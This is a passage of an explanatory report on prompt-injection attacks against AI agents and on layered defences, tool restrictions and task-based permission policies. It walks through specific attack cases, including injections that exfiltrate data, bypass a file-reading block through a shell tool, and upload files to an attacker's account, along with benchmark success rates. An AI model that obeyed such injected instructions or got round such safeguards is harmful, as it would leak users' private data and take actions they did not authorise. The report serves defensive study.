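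The coding results also show why it matters whether a rate counts attempts or scenarios. Against the stronger attacker, probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters. But the attacker had 200 attempts in each scenario, and succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. Anthropic describes these conditions as highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt.

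The browser test was easier in one respect, because its attacks were not tailored to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. Anthropic had developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them. Auto mode stopped all 1,100 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the result would still be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.27 per cent.

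Researchers have defeated many published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the injection to get past the defence, so Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Good results can also quickly become outdated, as they did for Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0 per cent succeeded within 15 attempts on a general benchmark from Gray Swan. In the September card, the rate was 4.8 per cent on an expanded version of that benchmark, and Opus 5 without safeguards failed in 7 of 110 browser scenarios.

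Fable 5.1 did better on the expanded benchmark, at 0.1 per cent after one attempt and 1.0 per cent after 15. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or improved on Opus 5 in every injection test.

The setting in which a model is most vulnerable can also change between versions. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 resisted attacks well when using a screen but poorly when coding, though the tests differed.

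Figures from other laboratories are harder to compare. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, as it does in an agentic browser. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark includes successful attacks on the Carbon version of Gemini 4, and that it knows of no other benchmark that does.

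### When one safeguard weakens another

Many of the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 tests involved a safeguard meant for a different danger. Anthropic's classifiers check for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and when one is triggered, an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the tests with the stronger coding attacker, this sent about 64 per cent of requests to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was among those requests, and none was among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

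This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all the attacks, because the injections that set off a hacking classifier may also have been the most dangerous ones. But the browser test had a similar pattern, with 21 of the 29 successful attacks coming through older models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, by contrast, the success rate was about the same whichever model answered. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. The case supports the warning from Kim and colleagues that adding one layer can weaken another, so developers have to test the layers together as well as one by one.

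### Injection as social engineering

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that filtering cannot be enough, because attackers increasingly use social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. It cites an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up between colleagues about a restructuring, but the sender falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In tests with one particular user request, for detailed research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

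To catch this email, a filter would need to know whether the company had really given that permission. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Suppose a landlord emails a tenant new bank details for the rent, and a fraudster with access to the landlord's account sends another tenant an email with the same wording. A classifier that receives only the emails has to treat them alike, so it either blocks a genuine request or lets the fraud through. Better training would not solve this, because the text doesn't show which email is genuine.

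OpenAI's alternative is to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules, but expects some customers to lie or make threats, so it also uses software to cap the refunds. The cap applies whether the worker is careful, mistaken or deceived. A fraudster can still obtain a refund below the cap, but the employer knows the largest possible loss in advance.

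In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Filters work on the source. For the sink, OpenAI gives the example of a check that detects when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party, then asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a related warning in December 2025: developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because language models, unlike databases, do not keep commands separate from data. It advised developers to design systems that limit the harm when a model treats data as commands. OpenAI's argument is about what the text contains rather than how models process it, so it applies even to a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly. Such a model might still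 act on the false bank details.

OpenAI's argument shows that no filter can catch everything, but filters may still be useful. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says such a model may not always be practical or affordable.

### The arithmetic of stacked layers

Suppose a defence has three layers and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, meaning that getting past one layer does not change an attack's chances against the next, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. If all three layers miss the same attacks, 10 per cent get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

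Even a small overlap in the attacks that the layers miss can remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose each of three layers misses 10 per cent of attacks overall. If the misses are fully independent, 0.1 per cent of attacks get through all three. If 1 per cent of attacks fool every layer and the layers miss the others independently, about 1.1 per cent get through, roughly ten times as many.

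Even if a safeguard lets through only 0.1 per cent of attacks, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If it lets through 10 per cent, the chance is about 65 per cent after only ten attempts.

Real attempts are not fully independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within 10 and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent within 10 and 99 per cent within 100. A likely explanation is that the model was vulnerable in some scenarios and resistant in others, where further attempts achieved little. The formula overstates the risk in such a test, but an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than it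 predicts.

Dependence also changes how the harm is spread among users. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If all the recipients use the same agent, most injections may fail against everyone, while a rare one succeeds against many users at once. The average success rate could still be 0.1 per cent, even though a successful email could affect far more than one user in a thousand.

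### Why similar models may fail together

In many defences, the agent, the classifier and the action checker are all language models, sometimes from the same family. They may have been trained on similar data and the same known attacks, so they may all miss a new kind of attack. They may also lack the same context. If neither the agent nor the classifier has the landlord's real account number, neither can recognise the false one.

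Attacks that work on one model often work on others. Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models, and some of the browser attacks that Anthropic developed against Opus 4.7 still worked on its newer models with safeguards turned off. These results make it unsafe to assume that an agent and its classifier fail independently, but they do not measure how often both fail on the same attack, because the models tested were used as agents.

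An extra layer can add very little. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of 8.0 per cent against Opus 4.5 alone. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 per cent, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4 per cent. The older safeguards may have missed the same attacks as the model, or the attacker may have found ways around them. Either way, the safeguards' value depended on how many of the attacks that fooled the model they could stop, which a detection rate measured on other attacks would not have shown.

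Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the layers different information. Anthropic's auto mode inspects both the content coming in and the actions going out, and Chrome's action checker does not see the raw web page. A deterministic limit differs even more from the model, because it does not interpret the attacker's text. If an email persuades the agent to request a large refund, the software still applies the same cap. The limit can fail if a developer sets it wrongly or leaves a way around it.

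### What probabilistic safeguards contribute

Fixed rules work poorly when the software enforcing them cannot determine what an action does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes this problem in web agents, whose actions are often just clicks and keystrokes. A click at the same position may select a search box on one page and confirm a payment on another, so a rule based on position would be useless. A model can read the page and judge what the click is likely to do. It can also notice a suspicious request that no developer thought to prohibit.

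Probabilistic safeguards also make attacks slower and easier to detect. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of leading the defender to block the attacker for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is then 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 per cent, even with unlimited attempts. Safeguards provide this benefit only if someone responds to the alarms and the attacker cannot return under another name. Google continuously tests Chrome's defences with automated attacks and can send fixes through automatic updates.

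How much a user can rely on these safeguards depends on what happens when they fail. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, advised against using even an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. A low failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that puts items in a shopping basket, since the user can remove them, but not for one that can send the user's savings to a stranger.

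## What does restricting an agent's tools guarantee?

The simplest way to limit an agent is to take tools away from it. If the software around the model does not carry out calls to a tool, the agent cannot use that tool. This guarantee depends only on that software, so it holds whatever the model outputs, even after a successful prompt injection.

In Brave's attack on Comet, the user had asked only for a summary of a Reddit discussion, which does not require access to email. If Comet's summary button had started an agent with no tools, the hidden comment could still have distorted the summary, but the agent could not have fetched the login code or posted it. Chaikin and Sahib add that people should never enter the more powerful mode by accident while browsing.

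### Leaving a tool out, refusing a call and giving an instruction

A developer who does not want an agent to send email can leave the email tool out of the list the model receives, make the software refuse any call to it, or tell the model not to use it. The instruction does not restrict the agent, because the tool still works and a prompt injection that overrides the instruction can make the agent use it.

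Leaving an email tool out of the list given to a model makes the model less likely to call it, because the model isn't told the tool's name or inputs. But a tool call is only text, and the model can still write the tool's name if it guesses it or reads it on a web page. The executor, the part of the software that runs the calls, must therefore enforce the restriction by checking each name against the tools allowed for the task and returning an error if the tool isn't among them. If the executor instead searches every installed function for a matching name, it will send the email.

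*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) compared attacks across several frameworks, the software kits used to build agents. One of them, AG2, limits which calls its executor will run, and this lowered the attack success rate without any inspection of what the model had read. The limit was incidental, but the paper recommends that other developers adopt it deliberately. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, applies a stricter test. Every control must hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent, so an instruction to the model cannot pass.

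Removing one tool may achieve little if another can do the same job. Google's coding product Antigravity deterministically blocked two of its agent's file-reading tools from opening certain files that often contain passwords. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a demonstration by PromptArmor in which the block worked as intended, but the model then read the same file with a general tool for running commands.

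### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI removes tools on a large scale with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans. According to the announcement, it "deterministically disables" features that an attacker could use to steal data from a conversation or connected app. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* lists the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, along with Business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most people and intends it for those with more to lose, such as executives and security teams.

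OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, describes these restrictions:

- Agent mode and deep research, which carries out long research tasks, do not run at all.
- Web browsing uses only cached pages, meaning copies that OpenAI has already stored.
- ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web and may not display images in its ordinary answers.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though the user can still upload them.
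- The user cannot give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

Someone who turns the setting on therefore gives up agentic browsing in ChatGPT. The help page does not mention the Chrome extension that replaced the Atlas browser.

The restriction to cached pages exists because requesting a page also sends information. A web address can contain text, and whoever runs the server can read it. If an injection gets the agent to open an address containing the user's private data, the data has left before any page loads. With a cached page, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing. However, search results may be old or missing. The protection works only if the software never fetches a missing page from the live web, since that request would reveal the address to the server.

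Images need the same treatment because displaying one can send a request to the server that holds it. Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could include images from outside servers, so the user could leak data just by opening an email.

Connected apps are the largest remaining route for data to leave. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and blocks actions that write to an app, when either conflicts with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, apps can remain available, and administrators choose which ones members can use and which actions are allowed in each. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable any action, even a read-only one, in an app they do not trust. It advises them to enable writing in a trusted app only if they can confirm that an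 attacker would not see the result. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data directly, but it can supply private data for an attacker to send out by another route.

The protection in a managed workspace therefore depends on its administrator. If the administrator lets ChatGPT post to a channel that outsiders can read, an injection can use that channel. But when another role grants a member a capability that the Lockdown Mode role restricts, the restriction applies.

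Lockdown Mode does not stop injections from reaching the model, so one in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The setting does not change ChatGPT's memory or affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak, and names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. The software can guarantee that agent mode will not start, but guaranteeing that no private data will leave would require closing every route out, including any that nobody has found.

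Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it does not rely on a second AI system that an attacker could also fool. He inferred that ChatGPT's normal settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI uses other safeguards in those settings, but it presents Lockdown Mode as the stricter choice for people with sensitive data.

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels in the same announcement. They mark features, such as internet access for Codex, whose network risks the industry has not yet fully addressed. The settings screen explains what changes when the user turns the feature on. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges the feature safe enough for general use. A label helps people decide whether to use a feature but does not change how the feature works.

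### Restricting combinations

Lockdown Mode mostly blocks routes for sending information out, and the agent can still read private data and text from strangers. This can be enough to prevent data theft. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that such theft needs all three of these: private data that the agent can reach, content that an attacker could have written, and a route for sending information out. He advises designers to remove whichever they can, and usually finds the outbound route easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful.

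The trifecta depends on everything the agent can do in a session, so checking each tool separately can miss it. One tool may also supply all three parts. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments from strangers, open private projects and publish changes. More often, users combine tools that together supply all three. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools from many suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog points out that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else the agent has access to.

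The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes a user's files on a stranger's instructions has not sent anything to anyone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening the third property. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
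- It changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. A person or some other reliable check must approve the actions of any agent that needs all three properties. Meta does not prescribe which property to remove, and the choice varies across its hypothetical examples.

| Agent | Property removed or limited | Method |
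|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Changing state and communicating | The user confirms bookings and payments, and the agent cannot open addresses it has composed itself |
| Web research assistant | Access to private data | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | Untrustworthy inputs | Software filters the agent's data by author |

An agent's configuration can also change during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could research on the open web first and then gain access to internal systems, provided that the software disables communication at that point and does not restore it. Communication has to stay disabled because text from the open web remains in the context window.

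Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) praised the rule for including changes of state and called it the best practical advice then available. How much the rule guarantees depends on how a designer removes the property. The research assistant cannot use logins that its browser does not have. The travel assistant can still make payments, so its protection depends on the user reading the confirmation, and Meta warns that people may approve such requests blindly.

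The rule is also coarse, since it treats each property as either present or absent. An agentic browser in the user's normal profile has all three as soon as it opens a stranger's page, so the rule requires supervision whether the agent is adding items to a shopping basket or transferring money out of a bank account. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. The research assistant, for example, could still submit an attacker's text to forms all over the web. Meta also says the rule does not cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers.

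Meta applies the rule to each session and says a session starts with a fresh context window. It does not specify whether saving notes for later sessions counts as a change of state. If it doesn't, a stranger's text could enter the notes in one session and influence the agent in the next, when it has different tools.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team of agents that breaks the Rule of Two even though each agent follows it, because one agent can pass text to another. The paper's alternative is a check, run before the team starts work, that maps the paths text can take. A team fails if both untrusted text and private data can reach an agent that can change state.

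### Narrower tools

A developer can replace a broad tool with several narrow ones instead of removing it. Trail of Bits recommends one tool per service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool, rather than one that can fetch anything. An agent with only the Gmail tool cannot open the website of the user's bank. But a general assistant might need dozens of such tools, and it would still be of little use on a site without one.

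Developers can also separate read access from write access. An agent that can search a mailbox but not send from it cannot forward the user's messages, even if one of them contains an instruction to do so. GitHub offers such a read-only mode, and about 17 per cent of its MCP users turn it on. But reading still brings private data and strangers' text into the context window, and a read request can itself carry information out.

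Anthropic designed Claude's page-fetching tool to address that last risk. The tool would open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so the model could not write private data into an address. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a gap. The tool was following its rule, but the rule also allowed links from pages it had already fetched. An attacker's site could therefore offer a set of links and learn something from the ones Claude chose. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow those links.

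### Limits on domains and methods

A developer can limit network access to the stage of a task that needs it. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, it first installs the software that a task needs, with full internet access. The agent then takes over, and by default has no internet access. Before the agent starts, OpenAI also removes any passwords and keys that the user configured for the set-up stage, so an injection cannot make the agent reveal them.

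Users who turn on internet access can restrict it to a list of domains. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list of sites that programmers commonly use to download software, and an empty list to which users can add their own. Users can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which are meant for retrieving information. This setting blocks POST, PUT and other requests that submit or change data.

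Neither limit is sufficient alone. A GET request can carry stolen data in its URL, so limiting methods does not stop a leak to an attacker's server. The list of domains would stop that leak, but a permitted domain may also host an attacker's account. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed traffic only to listed domains, one of which was Anthropic's own developer service. PromptArmor showed that an injection could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. Antigravity's default list had a simpler flaw, since it included a site where anyone can record incoming requests.

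Using both limits would block an upload like the one from Cowork, because uploads normally require one of the forbidden methods. But some tasks need those methods, and a site may still change something in response to a GET request.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on Codex when it runs on a user's own computer. The operating system enforces a sandbox that determines which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for permission. By default, commands have no network access and can write only in the current project. Web search is a separate tool and still works, but it uses OpenAI's stored index unless the user chooses live results.

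Someone who controls a domain name that Codex's network rules permit may be able to point it at a machine inside the user's private network after Codex has checked the name. OpenAI says that its check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Where such an attack is a concern, it recommends a further control at a lower level of the network.

### Hints from websites

With WebMCP, websites supply the tools, so the browser's developer cannot review them in advance. Besides the hint for untrusted output, Chrome's guidance for website developers (2026) describes a read-only hint for tools that do not change anything. It also describes a hint for consequential actions, such as money transfers, that lets the agent or browser ask the user to confirm.

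A site writes the hints about its tools, so a malicious site can lie. MCP has similar hints, and its maintainers write that they "aren't enforcement". A supplier can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. The maintainers direct developers to network controls or a sandbox if they need a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

Hints can still be useful if software gives warnings more weight than assurances. A false warning only makes the user confirm an action unnecessarily, while a false assurance can remove a confirmation that was needed. Codex, for example, always asks for approval when a tool's hints mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only. MCP's defaults are cautious too, treating a tool with no hints as one that may destroy data and contact outsiders.

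Google similarly advises developers of browser agents to assume that a WebMCP tool changes state unless its description or read-only hint clearly indicates otherwise. But a hostile site can supply both. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* that a false read-only hint alone led three models to call an attacker's tool in 87 per cent of runs on average, compared with none when the tool had a neutral description and no hint.

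A tool can do harm even if its read-only hint is accurate. Chrome's example is a tool that returns the user's favourite products, which changes nothing but reveals something about the user. For this reason, under WebMCP the browser also blocks other origins from using a site's tools unless the site lists them as permitted.

### A gate in front of every tool call

Most of the restrictions so far are fixed before the agent starts, but software can also allow or block each tool call as the model makes it. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested this kind of check on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands, read files and use its owner's accounts. Many earlier tests simulated those accounts, but the researchers gave OpenClaw a real server with working email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance, all under their control.

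The benchmark has 169 attacks. Each places an injection in one of seven channels and has one of five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox, disabling the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency. An attack counted as successful only if the injected content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged the results, and the researchers also checked for concrete effects such as sent emails and completed transactions.

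| Channel | Attacks | Success with GPT-5.3-Codex | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (three services) | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 20% | 2–20% |
| Local documents | 50 | 34% | 0–50% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 100% | 50–100% |
| Public tutorial posts | 50 | 0% | 0–20% |
| All channels | 169 | 27.2% | 10.7–29.6% |

The surrounding software explains much of the group-chat result. OpenClaw marked email and web pages as tool results, but it gave the model messages from other chat members in the same form as messages from its owner, and every model obeyed the strangers. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest overall rate of successful attacks, resisted every attack in a local document and all but one by email, but failed in the group chats as often as the other models.

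The defence had two layers. The first searched incoming text for known injection patterns. The second, the gate, checked each tool call before it ran, using fixed rules to allow it, block it or send it to a person for review. The gate examined the call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so it could let a tool list some files but stop it from reading a wallet's recovery phrase. It also took account of warnings from the first layer and whether the session had already handled suspect data. The researchers used general rules and added seven for the accounts and files in their own set-up.

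With both layers in place, the attack success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2 per cent to zero. The researchers then ran the agent on 123 ordinary tasks to measure how often the defence interfered with legitimate work. The gate sent eight of the 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

These results show that fixed rules can stop an attack even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. But the zero comes from rerunning the same attacks after Zhao and colleagues had written rules for those kinds of attack, so nobody tried to find a way around the gate. They tested the defence with only one model. An attack also counted as stopped if the gate sent it to a person, which assumes that the person would refuse. There were few interruptions partly because many of the ordinary tasks used tools that the added rules did not cover. Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions where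 an agent has access to more sensitive resources.

### What a click can do

The gate worked because a call to run a command contains the command, so software can find in it the name of a secret file or the address where the data would be sent. But a browser agent's click may contain only two coordinates, so the tool's name and arguments don't show whether the click will follow a link or delete an account.

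A tool for opening pages can also do more than read. Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack in which the agent silently signed the user in to the attacker's account just by opening a link. An agent that can't click or type, like Firefox's assistant, can still do little more than read. Once a developer allows clicking and typing, the list of permitted tools rules out almost nothing that the user could do by hand on the sites where they are signed in.

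## How can permissions depend on the task and the data involved?

An agent needs its email tool when the user asks it to send Alice an update, but not when the user asks for a summary of unread messages. During the summary, a stranger's email could make the agent use that tool to send out private information. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses these two tasks to show why a fixed list of permissions suits agents badly. A list that includes the email tool lets an attacker exploit it during the summary, while a list that omits it prevents the agent from sending the update.

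### Why fixed roles fit agents badly

Many organisations grant access by role, so that every accountant, for example, can open the same files. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems take little account of how sensitive the data is, why someone wants it, what happened earlier or who will receive it. An agent may have permission to use both a health app and a restaurant-booking service, but the user's medical details should go only to the health app.

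A context-dependent permission is a decision about one proposed action, based on the tool, its arguments (inputs such as the recipient of an email), the user, the task, the sensitivity of the data and what the agent has already read. The user matters because people want different things. Suppose a rule lets agents give passport details only to recognised airlines. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that this would obstruct someone who books through a specialist travel service, and would be too loose for someone who never wants to share passport details.

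*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two authorised break-in attempts that the team at IBM Research made on commercial systems in 2025. One target was an assistant that diagnoses faults in code stored on GitHub. Its developers considered that a user who tagged a fault report for the assistant had consented to everything it did next, but a tag only identifies the problem to work on. The testers took control of the assistant's server and found that the server could also reach copies of other repositories (collections of code) whose owners used the service.

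Eykholt and colleagues concluded that role-based control is insufficient for agents. They recommend basing access on the user's identity, the repository's owner, the sensitivity of the data, the type of tool and the circumstances in which it runs. For example, an ownership check could refuse a request for one customer's code during another customer's task. They also want the operating system to enforce strict limits, in case a malicious command runs anyway. They did not test how well these measures work.

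### Who writes the policy, and when

A policy is the set of rules that determines which actions an agent may take. Nobody can write one by hand for every task a general assistant might receive, so researchers have looked for ways to share or automate the work. Of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner surveyed, six let users write permissions in ordinary language, and five predict the policy from the request or other context. Twelve enforce their policies deterministically. None fully combines low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement.

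Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted the user often or let another model review actions, with little explanation or control. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. Progent also starts with a policy written by a model, but revises it as the agent works. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) designed *ceLLMate* for browser agents and ask websites to supply the rules.

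| System | Who writes the policy | What the model receives | Where software enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | A model, once per task | The request, tool documentation and information the developer trusts | Between the agent and its tools |
| Progent | A model, with updates during the task; people can add fixed rules | The request and tool list at first, then tool results | Between the agent and its tools |
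| ceLLMate | Website developers or other trusted parties; a model selects from their rules | The request and descriptions of the available rules | At the browser's web requests |

### Conseca: one policy for each request

Conseca does not give the model that writes the policy any text that an attacker could control. In the prototype, this model receives the user's request, the date and time, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. The policy it writes has rules for each tool, covering whether the agent may use the tool, what the arguments must look like and why. Ordinary software then checks every call against these rules.

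In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy allows the agent to send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids deleting emails because the task does not require it. If the agent proposes an urgent reply from Alice to a colleague's work address, the call passes all three checks and the software sends the email. If the agent then proposes deleting the message it has answered, the software blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent so it can try something else.

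Tsai and Bagdasarian ran an agent five times on a set of 20 tasks involving files and email. On average, it completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that prohibited all changes.

One security test of Conseca used a planted email that told the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This shows that permissions can change with the purpose of the task, but one planted email isn't enough to establish an attack success rate.

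Conseca works poorly when the necessary actions depend on something the agent has not read yet. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the policy writer cannot predict which tools that will take. Showing the policy writer the email would help, but would also expose it to any injection in the email.

### Progent: rules that can tighten during the task

Progent uses a policy made of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent lets a model revise the policy after reading outside text, and uses a separate check to limit the danger of doing so.

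Shi and colleagues illustrate the updates with a user who asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model therefore proposes permission to read emails and post on Slack, which needs approval because it expands the policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that recipient, and this change takes effect automatically. If an injection in a later email leads the agent to try to send the inbox to a stranger, the software blocks the call because no rule allows sending email, but the agent can still post the summary.

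An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, determines whether a policy change is a narrowing or an expansion. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning it allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change is an expansion. Between approvals, successive policies therefore satisfy A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …, a property Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement". It holds even if an injection completely compromises the model that proposes the updates.

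In tests with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent.

These main tests automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement restrains an attacker only if someone can refuse an expansion, so the low rates were due entirely to how well the model wrote policies. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5 per cent. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting.

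When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so there was little to review. But the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone or approve a malicious address.

### ceLLMate: rules on web requests

Neither Conseca nor Progent solves the problem of a click whose effect can't be determined from its coordinates. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot yet handle agents that work through a graphical interface. When Meng and colleagues stopped a browser agent from opening Hacker News directly, the agent reached it by searching for the site and clicking the result.

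Their solution is to check the web request that the browser sends after a click. On Amazon, for example, viewing the cart and placing an order produce different requests, wherever the buttons appear on the screen. A site's developers would publish an "agent sitemap", which matches each kind of request to an action such as "PlaceOrder". The developers or another trusted party would also write policies for these actions, some with conditions such as a maximum purchase price.

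When the user gives the agent a task, a model identifies the sites the task requires, selects the smallest sufficient set of policies for each site, and fills in details such as a $50 limit. The model receives only the request and the policy descriptions, so text on a page cannot influence the choice. The user can correct the selection before approving it. A browser extension then enforces the policies until the user changes them, and blocks sites unrelated to the task. Because the agent could get round a $50 limit by placing two $49 orders, the extension can also count orders.

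Meng and colleagues tested how well three models selected policies for 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. The models chose exactly the right policies at least 94 per cent of the time in every category. In shopping tasks that also required details such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the details right in 26 to 31 of 32 cases. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could finish under these policies. The extension made pages on GitLab, a site for managing code, load 7 to 15 per cent more slowly.

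For the security test, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken full control of the agent. The user's tasks were to comment on or upvote a problem report on GitLab. Scripts then attempted 12 harmful actions, such as deleting a project or giving an attacker access to it, and the extension blocked all of them. This is good evidence that the enforcement works regardless of the model, but the researchers chose attacks that the policy prohibited.

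### Conditions for a guarantee

All three designs aim for a guarantee that no action outside the policy will run. It depends on three conditions:

- Untrusted text cannot loosen the policy, either because the policy is final before the agent reads any such text or because the software isolates the policy from it.
- Software outside the model checks every action.
- The software refuses any action that no rule allows.

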